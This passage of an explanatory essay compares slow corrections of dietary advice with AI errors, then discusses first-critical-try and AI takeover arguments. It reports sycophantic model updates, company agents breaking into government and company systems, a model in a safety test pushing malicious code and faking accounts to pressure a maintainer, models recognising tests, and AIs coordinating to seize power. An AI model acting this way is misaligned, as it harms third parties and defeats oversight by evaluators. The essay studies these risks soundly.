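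Most of this analysis appeared more than forty years after the trial ended. The investigators presented some results at a conference in 1975, and Steven Broste analysed the deaths in a 1981 master's thesis, which no scientific paper cited for decades. A journal article did not appear until 1989. It reported no difference in deaths but, according to Veerman, immediately added that there was a favourable trend in some younger age groups. The trial's leader, Ivan Frantz, died in 2009. Two years later Christopher Ramsden, a researcher at the US National Institutes of Health who looks for lost trials, contacted Frantz's sons. One of them found the computer tapes in unlabelled boxes in the basement of his childhood home, according to Scientific American's *Records Found in Dusty Basement Undermine Decades of Dietary Advice*. Files for about half of the autopsies are still missing.

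Nobody knows why the team published so little. Ramsden and colleagues suggest that the investigators may have wanted to work out whether the theory was wrong or only the trial had failed. Frantz's son Robert suspects that the team found the other results less interesting once the diet had failed to reduce deaths. Meanwhile, Senator McGovern's committee had issued its Dietary Goals in 1977. Ramsden and colleagues wonder whether full publication would have changed that kind of advice.

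Critics think it should not have. In *Old data on dietary fats in context with current recommendations*, from Harvard's Nutrition Source, Walter Willett, who chaired Harvard's nutrition department, dismisses the trial as a "historical footnote". Mental hospitals were discharging many of their patients then, and nearly three-quarters of the participants left within a year. The investigators had planned to follow people for at least three years, but they followed them only while they were in hospital, about 15 months on average. Atherosclerosis develops much more slowly than that, so even a diet that prevents heart disease would have had little time to show a benefit.

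Beinortas and colleagues add that reports of the trial give different numbers of participants and deaths. The extra deaths on corn oil were among patients over 65, and in that age group more people had dropped out of the control group without explanation. When Beinortas and colleagues counted the excess dropouts as deaths and made a similar adjustment for the whole trial, the control group had the higher death rate.

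The critics are right that the trial is weak evidence about the effects of eating vegetable oil for decades. It also cannot show that cholesterol was a bad surrogate, because the diet might have prevented deaths that would have come later. But this was the largest trial of the advice, and the others are inconclusive too. When Ramsden and colleagues pooled it with four similar trials, 10,808 people in all, they found 13% more coronary deaths on the vegetable-oil diets, with a confidence interval from 17% fewer to 54% more. Willett objects that this range includes an important benefit, but it also includes considerable harm.

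Willett's case for polyunsaturated fat rests on observational studies, other trials, and the fat's effect on blood cholesterol. Veerman also cites a review of trials which found that eating less saturated fat slightly reduces cardiovascular risk. Willett makes a weaker argument from the fact that Americans have roughly doubled their intake of linoleic acid since the 1960s, while their death rate from coronary disease has fallen by more than 60%. Smoking and medical care also changed a great deal over those decades, so the decline does not show how much linoleic acid contributed.

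Surprisingly, both sides explain the result by proposing a value for c, an effect of this diet that a cholesterol test would miss. Ramsden and colleagues suspect that large amounts of linoleic acid make LDL particles more prone to oxidation, which could damage the arteries. Willett mentions that the diet contained almost no omega-3 fats, and that its special margarine may have been high in the most dangerous types of trans fat.

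### Peanuts

Pediatricians settled a dispute about peanuts much faster. In 2000 the American Academy of Pediatrics recommended that children eat no peanut until age three. In 2008 it reported that no convincing evidence supported the delay, but it did not tell parents what to do instead, according to *Assessment of Pediatrician Awareness and Implementation of the Addendum Guidelines*. The academy could drop the recommendation without knowing whether the advice had done harm, because it only had to admit that the advice lacked support.

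The first evidence of harm came from comparing children in two countries. *Relevance of Early Introduction of Cow's Milk Proteins* recounts that peanut allergy was much more common among Jewish children in Britain than among children in Israel, where far more babies ate peanut before they were nine months old. British and Israeli families differ in many other ways, so the comparison could not prove that eating peanut early prevented allergy, but researchers could test that idea within a few years.

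A trial called Learning Early About Peanut Allergy (LEAP) enrolled babies aged 4 to 11 months who were at high risk of peanut allergy because they had severe eczema or an egg allergy. Researchers assigned some to avoid peanut and the others to eat 6 grams of peanut protein a week. In 2015 they reported that eating peanut had reduced peanut allergy at age five by 81%. They didn't need a surrogate measure, because the allergy itself appeared early enough for them to count cases.

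New guidance for high-risk babies followed the same year, and an expert panel expanded it in 2017. Since 2021, American guidance has favoured giving peanut and egg at four to six months to all babies who have not already reacted to them, according to Children's Hospital of Philadelphia.

Researchers at the Philadelphia hospital then used the medical records of children aged three and under to check whether allergies had fallen (Gabryszewski, Dudley and colleagues, *Guidelines for Early Food Introduction and Patterns of Food Allergy*, Pediatrics, 2025). Doctors diagnosed peanut allergy in 0.79% of the children who entered the study between September 2012 and August 2014, before the new guidance. The figure was 0.53% for children who entered between September 2015 and August 2017, and 0.45% for those who entered between February 2017 and January 2019. Diagnoses of any food allergy of this immediate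 type fell from 1.46% to 0.93%.

The fall looks like a successful correction, though the study cannot show that the guidance caused all of it. The records came from 48 practices, which may not represent the country. A commentary published with the study called for testing children directly, for instance by feeding them the food under supervision. HCPLive's *Early Peanut Introduction Guidelines Linked to Drop in Food Allergy Rates* (2025) also describes an analysis of whether the trend changed when the guidance came out. Diagnoses of food allergy overall fell faster afterwards, but the drop in peanut allergy was small and not significant.

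The researchers also lacked information about what the babies ate. In a 2021 survey, 17% of American caregivers said they had introduced peanut before seven months, and 59% by twelve months. If eating peanut early cuts every baby's risk by 81%, as it did for the high-risk babies in LEAP, peanut allergy would fall by about 14% with 17% of babies eating it early, and by about 48% with 59%. The observed fall was 43%. So the guidance could explain nearly all of it, but only if most of the 59% ate peanut because of the guidance and starting as late as twelve months still protects babies.

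*Are Early Food Allergen Introduction Guidelines Helping to Reduce IgE-mediated Food Allergy?* (Knab, 2025) also reports that milk allergy fell while egg allergy did not. The 2015 and 2017 guidance was about peanut, so the fall in milk allergy may mean that doctors also changed how they diagnose allergies. The hospital estimates that early feeding prevents one food allergy for about every 200 babies. That is close to the figure you get if you credit the guidance with the entire fall in food allergy of 0.53 percentage points (1 ÷ 0.0053 ≈ 190).

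The new advice also seems to have a downside. Chin, Doroudchi and colleagues (2025) found in *Rising trends in infant ER encounters for food-induced allergic reactions* that food reactions at one Los Angeles medical centre rose from 21 to 109 per 10,000 emergency visits by infants between 2013 and 2024. They found no such rise among children aged two to five. The numbers are small, with 162 infant visits over the whole period. Infant reactions probably rose because some babies are already allergic when they first try a food, and they now try it sooner. Reactions that needed repeated treatment or a hospital stay did not become more common.

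The evidence that feeding infants peanut early prevents allergy therefore comes mainly from LEAP. It took another ten years to establish from the medical records that the correction was probably reaching ordinary families.

### Trans fats

Food companies made most trans fats by adding hydrogen to vegetable oil, which turns it partly solid. According to *Advances in Nutrition Science and Integrative Physiology*, they used more of these oils from the 1960s to the 1980s as they cut back on animal fats in response to public health advice. The advice against animal fats therefore encouraged the use of a substitute that proved harmful.

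In 1990 researchers reported feeding 59 healthy people three diets for three weeks each. Compared with oleic acid, the main fat in olive oil, trans fat raised LDL cholesterol and lowered HDL cholesterol, higher levels of which usually go with a lower risk of heart disease. Trans fat raised LDL less than saturated fat did, so anybody who looked only at LDL would have preferred it to butter. Large observational studies, such as Harvard's Nurses' Health Study, then linked trans fats to disease. The evidence from cholesterol, a surrogate measure, agreed with the evidence about illness, which was enough to act on without a trial lasting decades.

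Governments and companies responded at different speeds. Manufacturers in the Netherlands and some other European countries began reducing trans fats in 1995, according to *Molecular Approaches Reduce Saturates and Eliminate trans Fats in Food Oils*. Denmark set a legal limit in 2003. The US Food and Drug Administration proposed putting trans fats on food labels in 1999, according to *Margarines and Fast-Food French Fries*, but did not declare partially hydrogenated oils unsafe until 2015. The resulting ban took effect in 2018, as *Ultra-processed Plant Foods* notes. Between 1990 and 2010, trans fats supplied 2.9% of calories in North America and 1.1% in Western Europe.

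### What made some corrections faster

The error in peanut advice was easier to find than an error in advice about fat, partly because allergies show sooner. A child's peanut allergy shows by the age of five, but eight years was too short to settle how a low-fat diet affects women's hearts.

The effect in LEAP was also much larger. To detect a difference between two equal groups, a trial needs a number of cases roughly proportional to 1/(ln r)², where r is the ratio of the two risks. LEAP found an 81% reduction, so r was 0.19. The Women's Health Initiative hoped to find a 14% reduction, an r of 0.86, which by this formula takes about 120 times as many cases to detect. Coronary disease is also rare in any one year, so researchers have to enrol tens of thousands of people to see enough cases, and then persuade them to eat differently for years. LEAP's researchers needed far fewer families,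 and only had to persuade them to give a baby some peanut every week or none at all.

Prompt publication also matters, though it cannot make up for a weak trial. The Women's Health Initiative published its heart results within a year of the trial's planned end, and they were still inconclusive. If the Minnesota investigators had published as quickly, McGovern's committee would have known in 1977 that the largest trial of vegetable oils had found no benefit and that most of its patients had left early. That might not have changed the committee's advice, but it would have been a good reason to fund another trial.

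Trans fats show how long the remaining steps can take after the evidence is available. Denmark limited trans fats 13 years after the 1990 feeding trial, while the United States took 28 years to ban them. Both countries had access to the same research, so better science would not have closed the 15-year gap.

Even the peanut advice could have been corrected sooner. The academy withdrew it after eight years, and a trial showed that it was wrong fifteen years after it was issued. The trial needed to follow each child for only about five years, and researchers could have started one like it when the academy issued the advice.

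These comparisons rest on a few cases and leave out errors that nobody has found. The guidelines may still include advice that does a little harm to many people after thirty years and that no trial can practically test.

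## Which AI errors show quickly and which can be undone

There is no typical delay between an AI error and its discovery. In 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, noticed a faulty update within about two days. In 2026 it took up to eight weeks to notice that one of its AI agents (models that carry out computer tasks by themselves) had broken into an Australian government website. Errors also differ in how much of the damage people can undo, and this can't be inferred from how quickly they show, since even an error noticed at once may be permanent.

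| | Mostly reversible | Not reversible |
|---|---|---|
| Shows within days | A ChatGPT update that made the model flatter its users (2025) | Model weights that Microsoft researchers published before a required test (2024) |
| Takes months or years to show | An AI agent's break-in at an Australian government website (2026) | Growths that doctors may miss after getting used to AI help (2025) |

The last entry is the least certain, partly because few people used AI before 2022. If an AI error takes ten years to show, nobody could have documented it yet.

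### A ChatGPT update withdrawn within days

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Staff watched how people used it over the weekend and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. That night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

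All five steps of error correction therefore took about five days. The effect was immediate, and ChatGPT had around 500 million weekly users who could notice it. OpenAI could also restore the old version without knowing exactly what had gone wrong. The update combined several changes, each of which had looked like an improvement when staff tested it alone. One trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI suspected that the changes had together weakened the main training signal that limited flattery.

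Central banks can also correct an error without knowing its cause, but they can't undo it as fully as OpenAI could by rolling back to an exact copy of its earlier model. Cutting an interest rate back to last year's level does not bring back last year's economy.

The rollback did not undo what people had done on the model's encouragement, and OpenAI gave no estimate of how many had acted on it. The change was also large and sudden, which probably helped users notice it. If each update had made ChatGPT slightly more flattering than the last, users would have had no sharp contrast to complain about. OpenAI has since promised to treat this kind of behaviour as a reason to block a launch, and to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction (*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*).

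### Published weights

If OpenAI had published the weights of that update, restoring the old version on its own servers would not have removed the new one from other people's computers. Paul Roetzer of the Marketing AI Institute made this point at the time.

Something similar had already happened on a small scale in April 2024, when researchers at Microsoft published the weights of a language model called WizardLM-2 and took them down about a day later. They said publicly that they had accidentally skipped toxicity testing, a required check for abusive or harmful output. People had already downloaded the model, and some posted copies. Microsoft found its mistake sooner than OpenAI found the flattery, but taking down the weights did not remove those copies. The model was probably no more dangerous than others already available, so the mistake seems to have done little harm.

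Developers have to do any important checks before they publish a model's weights, because it may be too late to correct errors after the first few downloads. A developer who later finds a flaw can publish a better version, but nobody has to install it, and people who want to exploit the flaw have a good reason to keep the old one.

A permanent effect can be good. Researchers can keep studying a published model after its developer loses interest, and may find errors the developer missed. Irreversible harm can also be trivial. Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, ASD (2026), describes an AI assistant that removed another customer from a gym's waiting list while booking classes for its user. The assistant could not reverse this, but presumably the customer could find another class.

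### Skills and dependence

Some effects of AI may take as long to establish as the effects of a diet. For instance, doctors who rely on AI might gradually become worse at working without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for this in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. During a colonoscopy, doctors search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer over many years. Four Polish clinics had introduced an AI system that marks suspicious growths on the screen. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before the clinics introduced the system with 648 performed without AI in the three months after.

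In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before they began using AI and 22.4% after. The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who had got used to the AI were less attentive when it was off.

But this was an observational study, and other things changed at the same time. The clinics performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those with AI, so the doctors may have been busier. They also found adenomas in only about 25% of the patients they examined with AI, a smaller share than they had found without it a few months earlier, even though AI is supposed to raise that figure. Something other than lost skill, such as workload or a different mix of patients, therefore probably explains part of the fall.

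Adenoma detection is a surrogate measure for cancer. Most adenomas never become cancer, so a study that counted cancers would need many more patients and perhaps a decade. Doctors could presumably recover their skill at finding adenomas by practising without AI, although the study did not test this. If a missed adenoma had already become cancer, it would be too late to prevent the disease by removing it.

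A randomised trial has examined emotional dependence on chatbots, but it leaves open whether using them more causes it. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) assigned 981 people to different versions of ChatGPT, with text or voice, and to different kinds of conversation, for four weeks. People who used it more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it, and to socialise less. But the researchers did not assign the amount of use, so lonely people may have chosen to use it more, just as the women in the low-fat diet trial who changed their diets most may have differed from the others to begin with. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot.

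Long trials of AI use will get harder to run. To learn what ten years of heavy use does to people, researchers would need a comparison group willing to avoid AI for most of that time, and fewer people are likely to agree each year.

### How long the 2026 agent incidents stayed hidden

The incidents of 2026 show how long some AI errors go unnoticed and unreported. The best-documented delay concerns Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government gave to parliament.

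On June 19 OpenAI had an internal agent researching medical spending without the usual safeguards. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, the agent hacked into a website that publishes Medicare statistics and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12, after a review covering "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On September 10 OpenAI reported it to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, using an email address for security tips from the public. Agency staff saw the email about 36 hours later and confirmed the weakness on September 15. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

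| Step | Days |
|---|---|
| OpenAI discovers the break-in | up to 54 |
| OpenAI tells Services Australia | at least 29 |
| The news reaches the prime minister's office | 9 |
| Total | 92 |

Australia's prime minister said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal the breach (Kobie, 2026). The agency had begun repairs within days of reading the email, so nearly all of the delay came before then. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, deleted anything or kept its access. If it did none of these things, the harm was small, but anyone else who found the weakness could have used it all summer.

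OpenAI was also slow to notice or disclose other incidents. One of its agents spent days hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI reportedly noticed only well after the attack had been contained and the FBI alerted (iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*). A group of OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters exposed it, and that some employees had known for weeks.

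By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company rated two of the latest cases as critical but took months to discover or disclose them.

Anthropic had a longer delay. In July 2026 it searched about 141,000 transcripts, records of what its models had done, and found three cases in which a model had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that this search missed some transcripts, and that in August staff found a fourth case, which dated from January. These delays cover only incidents that somebody eventually found, so the average for all incidents is probably longer.

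The Medicare break-in was complete within an hour or so, and OpenAI presumably had a record of it from that day, but nobody had read the record. A company can shorten this kind of lag by paying for more monitoring, whereas in nutrition no amount of measurement makes heart disease show sooner. A company can also decide to shorten the time between finding an incident and telling the victim.

There are too many transcripts for people to read. After finding the fourth case, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had its model Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. A person checking one a minute for eight hours every day would need more than 50 years to review those. The search found the same four cases and no others of similar severity. But it depends on an AI reviewer noticing what matters, and a model that gives a plausible excuse for its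 actions can fool such a reviewer.

Disclosure led to changes. In September OpenAI introduced a process for staff to report safety issues (Fried and Sabin, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, 2026). It also introduced a framework for publishing them, under which it released six cases at once (Forlini, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, 2026). Anthropic improved its containment and monitoring and set out practices for the outside companies that test its models, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Australia set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and its government now has a stronger case for the AI safety law it wants to introduce in 2027. It is too early to know whether these changes have made incidents rarer.

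### Tests before release

The tests that AI companies run before a release are surrogate measures of how the model will behave in use. Before the sycophantic update, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it, but some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, so it had to choose between the testers' impressions and the favourable numbers, and it relied on the numbers. These accurately measured whether people liked the answers, but not whether the answers were good for them.

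How a model does in tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky it will be in the real world, a problem that Bengio and colleagues call the "evaluation gap" in the International AI Safety Report. The gap is especially a problem for tests of whether a model will misbehave. *Investigating models for misalignment*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), distinguishes these from tests of what a model can do. A model that writes a working cyberattack has shown that it can, but one that declines to attack during a test might still attack on another occasion.

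A model can score well on a test of ability by cheating, even if it lacks the skill being tested. UK AISI found that every model it examined sometimes tried to cheat on a cybersecurity test.

### When the model recognises the test

In July 2026 AISI tested whether Anthropic's model Mythos 5 could retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm (iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber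 test*).

Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that the institute was at first unsure when, or how far, the model had understood that it was acting in the real world. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) investigated this by replaying the incident in a simulation. On long tasks a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to that summary, indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Mythos 5 continued the attack every time. When they stopped and asked it directly, it usually answered that attacking would harm a real person. Even when they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Asking a model what it thinks is right is therefore a poor way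 to predict what it will do.

The researchers then ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios to see how often each would try to deliver malicious code to an outsider. They also read the models' written reasoning to see why a model stopped when it did.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 60% | Practical obstacles |
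| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 0% | Practical obstacles |

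Two models, Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5, scored zero, but GPT-5.5 might still attack where attacking was easier, because it mostly reasoned that an attack would not work. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be wrong or outside its task.

Anthropic's newer models did much better than Mythos 5, but they were also much more likely to suspect they were being tested. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say with confidence whether the newer models are better behaved or better at spotting tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about this.

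Some simple arithmetic shows the problem. Let u be how often a model attacks when it believes the situation is real, and let p be the share of tests that it recognises. If it never attacks in a test it recognises, the measured rate is

m = (1 − p) × u.

If a model attacks 60% of the time when it believes a situation is real (u = 60%) and never attacks when it recognises a test, it will score 30% if it recognises half of its tests. If it recognises 99.5% of them, it will score 0.3%, the same as Mythos 5.1, but it will still attack 60% of the time in real use if it believes that use is real.

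This calculation also gives some reason for optimism, because recognition alone could explain the fall from 60% to 0.3% only if Mythos 5.1 had recognized almost every scenario as a test. Better training probably explains part of the improvement, but nobody can say how much, because researchers can count only the suspicions that a model writes down, and it may act on others.

Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. It may have attacked because it took the victims to be imaginary, so the researchers left it out of their replay of the July incident. They still recommend treating misbehaviour in a simulation as important evidence. In July, Mythos 5 had reasoned that its target was simulated when it was a real person.

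An AI model may behave differently when it recognises a test, whereas blood cholesterol does not change because a laboratory is about to measure it. Cholesterol can also mislead researchers, but a long trial can estimate any effects of a diet that cholesterol doesn't reflect, and the estimate should still hold for the next group of patients. AI models may get better at recognising tests with each new version, so a test that worked well on last year's model may reveal little about this year's. Training can make this worse. If developers keep adjusting a model until it passes, they may be teaching it to behave well or to recognise the test, and its score rises either way.

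More realistic tests are the obvious remedy, but they can cause harm. The July test was realistic because it used the internet, and this led to an attack on a real person. AISI no longer gives models internet access as standard in its cyber tests. That was surely right, but it means relying more on simulations, which models are learning to recognise.

### Errors that may show too late

People found all of these errors while they could still respond, even if they could not undo everything. Some AI errors might be found too late for that. A model that behaves well in tests and in ordinary use, while people can still switch it off, may be safe, or it may be one that would resist control once it had enough access and ability to succeed. Its record would look the same either way. If it would resist, the first clear evidence might come only after people could no longer stop it, when even a quick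 decision would be too late.

Nobody has documented such an error. That is only weak evidence that it can't happen, since today's models may simply not be capable enough.

The 2026 incidents give some reason to expect warnings before a large failure. Mythos 5 attacked a stranger's software project while the stranger could still refuse the code, and AISI identified the attack the same month. People who worry about a first critical try doubt that a small failure will always come before a large one, or that fixing the small one would prevent the large one.

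## The argument that an AI catastrophe allows only one try

The *first critical try* is the first occasion on which an AI failure would be beyond recovery, so that nobody could learn from it and try again. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave the idea a central place in a list he published in June 2022 of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. MIRI's *AGI Ruin* is an edited copy of that list. He returned to the idea on May 4, 2026, in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person. Put together, the argument runs like this:

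1. Someone will eventually run an AI that could kill everyone if it turned against people.
2. If it does, nobody will be left to find the mistake and try again.
3. Developers therefore can't learn to make such an AI safe by watching one fail. They have to work out how to survive it from experiments on weaker AI, whose failures don't kill everyone.
4. Weaker AI differs from the lethal kind in ways that matter, if only because it is too weak to win.
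5. So the developers' theory has to work the first time, in conditions where nobody has tested it.

In the 2022 list, Yudkowsky accepts that people can gather "all sorts of information" from experiments on weaker AI. He also accepts that researchers with a hundred years and unlimited retries would work out which ideas succeed. He expects them to get neither, because he thinks that within about two years of the first developer becoming able to destroy the world, several others would be able to as well.

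How worrying this is depends mostly on how different the weaker AI is from a more powerful one. Yudkowsky compares the problem to deciding whom to trust with a billion dollars. Seeing someone repay a ten-dollar loan tells you little, because they know ten dollars isn't worth stealing. Similarly, an AI that reasons well could see that it has no chance of taking over yet, and so behave well.

The 2022 list gives another reason for doubt, based on the order in which problems appear. *Alignment* means getting an AI to pursue the goals its developers intend, and one way it can fail is that the AI behaves well in order to deceive them. Lacking better information, Yudkowsky guesses that this problem would be about the middle one to appear as AI becomes more capable. If so, about half of the problems would first appear in an AI that may already be deceiving its developers. Developers could try to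 provoke the later problems early, in a laboratory, but this would be enough only if they foresaw all the dangerous ones, managed to produce them, and found solutions that still work on a much stronger AI.

### A project with many parts and one try

The 2026 post begins with Viking 1, a lander that NASA sent to Mars in the 1970s. Nobody could go there to repair it, so the engineers had designed it to accept new software by radio. On November 11, 1982, after the lander had worked for six years, they sent an update to stop its battery from running too low. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. This left the antenna pointing the wrong way, so the lander could not receive a correction. The engineers tried to work out where the antenna might be pointing but never regained contact.

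The radio link let engineers correct many of the Mars lander's faults from Earth, but not a fault in the link itself. People who run a powerful AI would similarly depend on being able to monitor it, retrain it and switch it off. A failure that disabled these abilities would be hard to correct, even if everything else could still be repaired. The closest parallel in monetary policy is when interest rates reach their floor near zero, but even then the committee can still meet and use other tools.

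NASA lost another spacecraft, the Mars Observer, three days before it was due to enter orbit in 1993. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve, collected in the pipes during eleven months of weightlessness, and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA knew the relevant physics and had experience from earlier probes. But engineers could not reproduce eleven months of weightlessness on the ground, so even careful tests might have missed the leak.

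Yudkowsky's third example is the Maginot Line, the fortifications France built along much of its border after the First World War. The French army left a gap at the Ardennes forest, expecting the Germans to need at least three days, and probably a week, to get through it. The Germans came through faster in May 1940, and France fell. French soldiers had many chances to fight German soldiers and could survive losing some of those fights, but France had only one chance to defend itself in that war. Yudkowsky calls it a fallacy of composition to conclude that a project allows many tries because its parts do. A shoe company can redesign its shoe many times, but its founders usually get only one try at building the company before the money runs out.

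A commenter under the post restated all three cases in terms of control theory, the study of how to keep a system on course. The cases also fit the five steps of error correction. Nothing on the Mars Observer measured the leak, so correction stopped at the second step. The Viking engineers soon knew they had lost contact, but none of their new decisions could take effect. France could see the error and respond to it, but the five delays added up to more than T, the time before the harm became permanent.

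All of these examples are failures, so they can't show how often a first attempt fails. Another commenter, a former aerospace engineer, gave failure rates for cubesats, small satellites that universities and companies build from standard parts. Until around 2009, about half of them never made contact after launch or went silent within days. The failure rate later fell to around 20%. The engineer attributes most of the improvement to companies that launched many copies of the same satellite, and to parts that had already flown on other people's satellites, both of which made each launch less of a first try.

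### What 300 clean trials can show

Suppose a developer puts a model through 300 trials and it never does anything dangerous. If the model's true failure rate is f, and the trials are independent of each other, the chance of 300 clean results is

(1 − f)³⁰⁰.

The chance of a clean record falls to 5% when the failure rate, f, is just under 1%. At any higher rate, a clean record would be even less likely, so statisticians say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives the same answer. To show that a model fails less than once in a million uses, a developer would therefore need about three million clean trials.

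More trials help only if the next case resembles the ones already tested. Yudkowsky's 2026 post argues that this is why nobody can get a solid statistical guarantee for a new space probe, and that the same applies to superintelligence. Let s be the chance that the next case resembles the tests in every way that matters, and let g be the failure rate if it doesn't. The overall chance of failure is

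s × f + (1 − s) × g.

If f is 1%, s is 90%, and the model would fail half the time in unfamiliar conditions, the chance of failure is 0.9% + 5%, or 5.9%. If the developer runs 3,000 clean trials instead of 300, f falls to 0.1%, but the chance of failure falls only to about 5.1%. Almost all of the remaining risk comes from the chance that the tests were unrepresentative, which running more of the same tests doesn't reduce.

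Dietary authorities face this problem too. When they extended early peanut feeding from the high-risk babies in the LEAP trial to nearly all babies, they were betting that the result would carry over. If it hadn't, paediatricians could have found out and changed the advice again. On a critical try, people would find out whether the tests were representative only when it was too late to act on the answer.

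Engineers who can't test under real conditions have to rely on theory. NASA could predict most of what would happen to the Mars Observer because physicists understood the forces and materials involved, which is why it nearly reached its orbit. Yudkowsky compares AI developers to alchemists, who had many recipes that worked but could not predict which new ones would. He also thinks the change from today's AI to superintelligence would be far greater than the change from NASA's test chambers to space. That seems likely if developers get there in one leap, but we can't infer the size of s or g from the comparison.

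### When having one try is a problem

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that people survive critical tries every day. In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (Carlsmith, 2024), he gives the example of drinking from a bottle of water. If the water contains a deadly poison, the drinker can't learn from the mistake, but poison is so unlikely that nobody minds. Every existential risk also rules out learning from failure, but we can't tell from that alone how likely failure is.

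As a commenter under Yudkowsky's post observed, Germany also had only one try in 1940, and its plan worked. So knowing that a project allows only one try is not enough to estimate its odds of success. You also need to know how hard the task is and how closely the practice resembled the real thing.

Another commenter asked whether "one shot" adds anything to the word "extinction", since extinction is always irreversible. It does, because some extinction threats allow more than one attempt to prevent them. Suppose an asteroid will hit the Earth in ten years. If the first mission to deflect it fails, people can study what went wrong and launch another if they have time, and the failure usually won't make the asteroid arrive sooner. Launching a hostile superintelligence would be different because the AI might stop anyone from making a second attempt.

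Carlsmith also stresses that people can learn from failures short of catastrophe, for instance by catching an AI trying to take over and studying what it did. And people sometimes succeed at a complex task the first time, as with the moon landing, after practising in conditions that are safer but similar enough. He thinks much of the worry about critical tries is the belief that nobody can practise for AI in this way. Someone could reject that belief and still accept that there will be a critical try.

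### Which AIs could take over

Carlsmith places the first critical try at the point when AI first gains what he calls a decisive strategic advantage, the power to kill or disempower everyone if it tried. Until then AI can't carry out a takeover, but from that point on people are safe only if it chooses not to. People might not know when that point had arrived. Getting past it safely would not end the danger, since someone might then build a stronger AI with the same power.

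It matters whether one AI would have this power by itself. Carlsmith distinguishes four possibilities and considers how people could prevent each, other than by never building superhuman AI.

| Who could take over | Can people prevent it? | How |
|---|---|---|
| One AI alone | Possibly, and Carlsmith thinks they should try | Keep the rest of the world strong enough to resist any single AI |
| Several AIs working together | Harder | Stop the AIs from coordinating, and rely less on AI agents to restrain one another |
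| Several AIs acting separately within a short time | Harder still | Preventing coordination is not enough |
| Several AIs acting separately over a long time | Easier than when they act within a short time | Notice and reverse each grab for power before the next |

People would spread power widely and keep improving their defences so that no single AI becomes too strong. This could fail if one AI improved itself very quickly or started far ahead of the rest. It may also create a new problem, because a company might need other advanced AIs to detect a superintelligent hacker or to supervise an assistant whose work no human understands. Those AIs could restrain any one of them, but they might overpower everyone else if they all worked together.

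Carlsmith thinks people could delay or prevent a coordinated AI takeover by denying the AIs any private way to communicate, although he expects that to be difficult with highly superhuman ones. People could also use defences that don't depend on AI agents, such as software whose properties humans can check. Overall, he thinks that if development continues unabated, some group of AIs will likely be able to take over eventually by coordinating.

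Cutting off communication between AIs would not help if they could overwhelm people without a common plan. A war might give many of them a good opportunity to seize power at the same time. Or one AI might make a visible attempt, and others might join in because they expected it to win. The time between attempts then matters. If a second AI escapes six months after the first, people may have regained full control by then, but they probably won't have if the gap is a few days.

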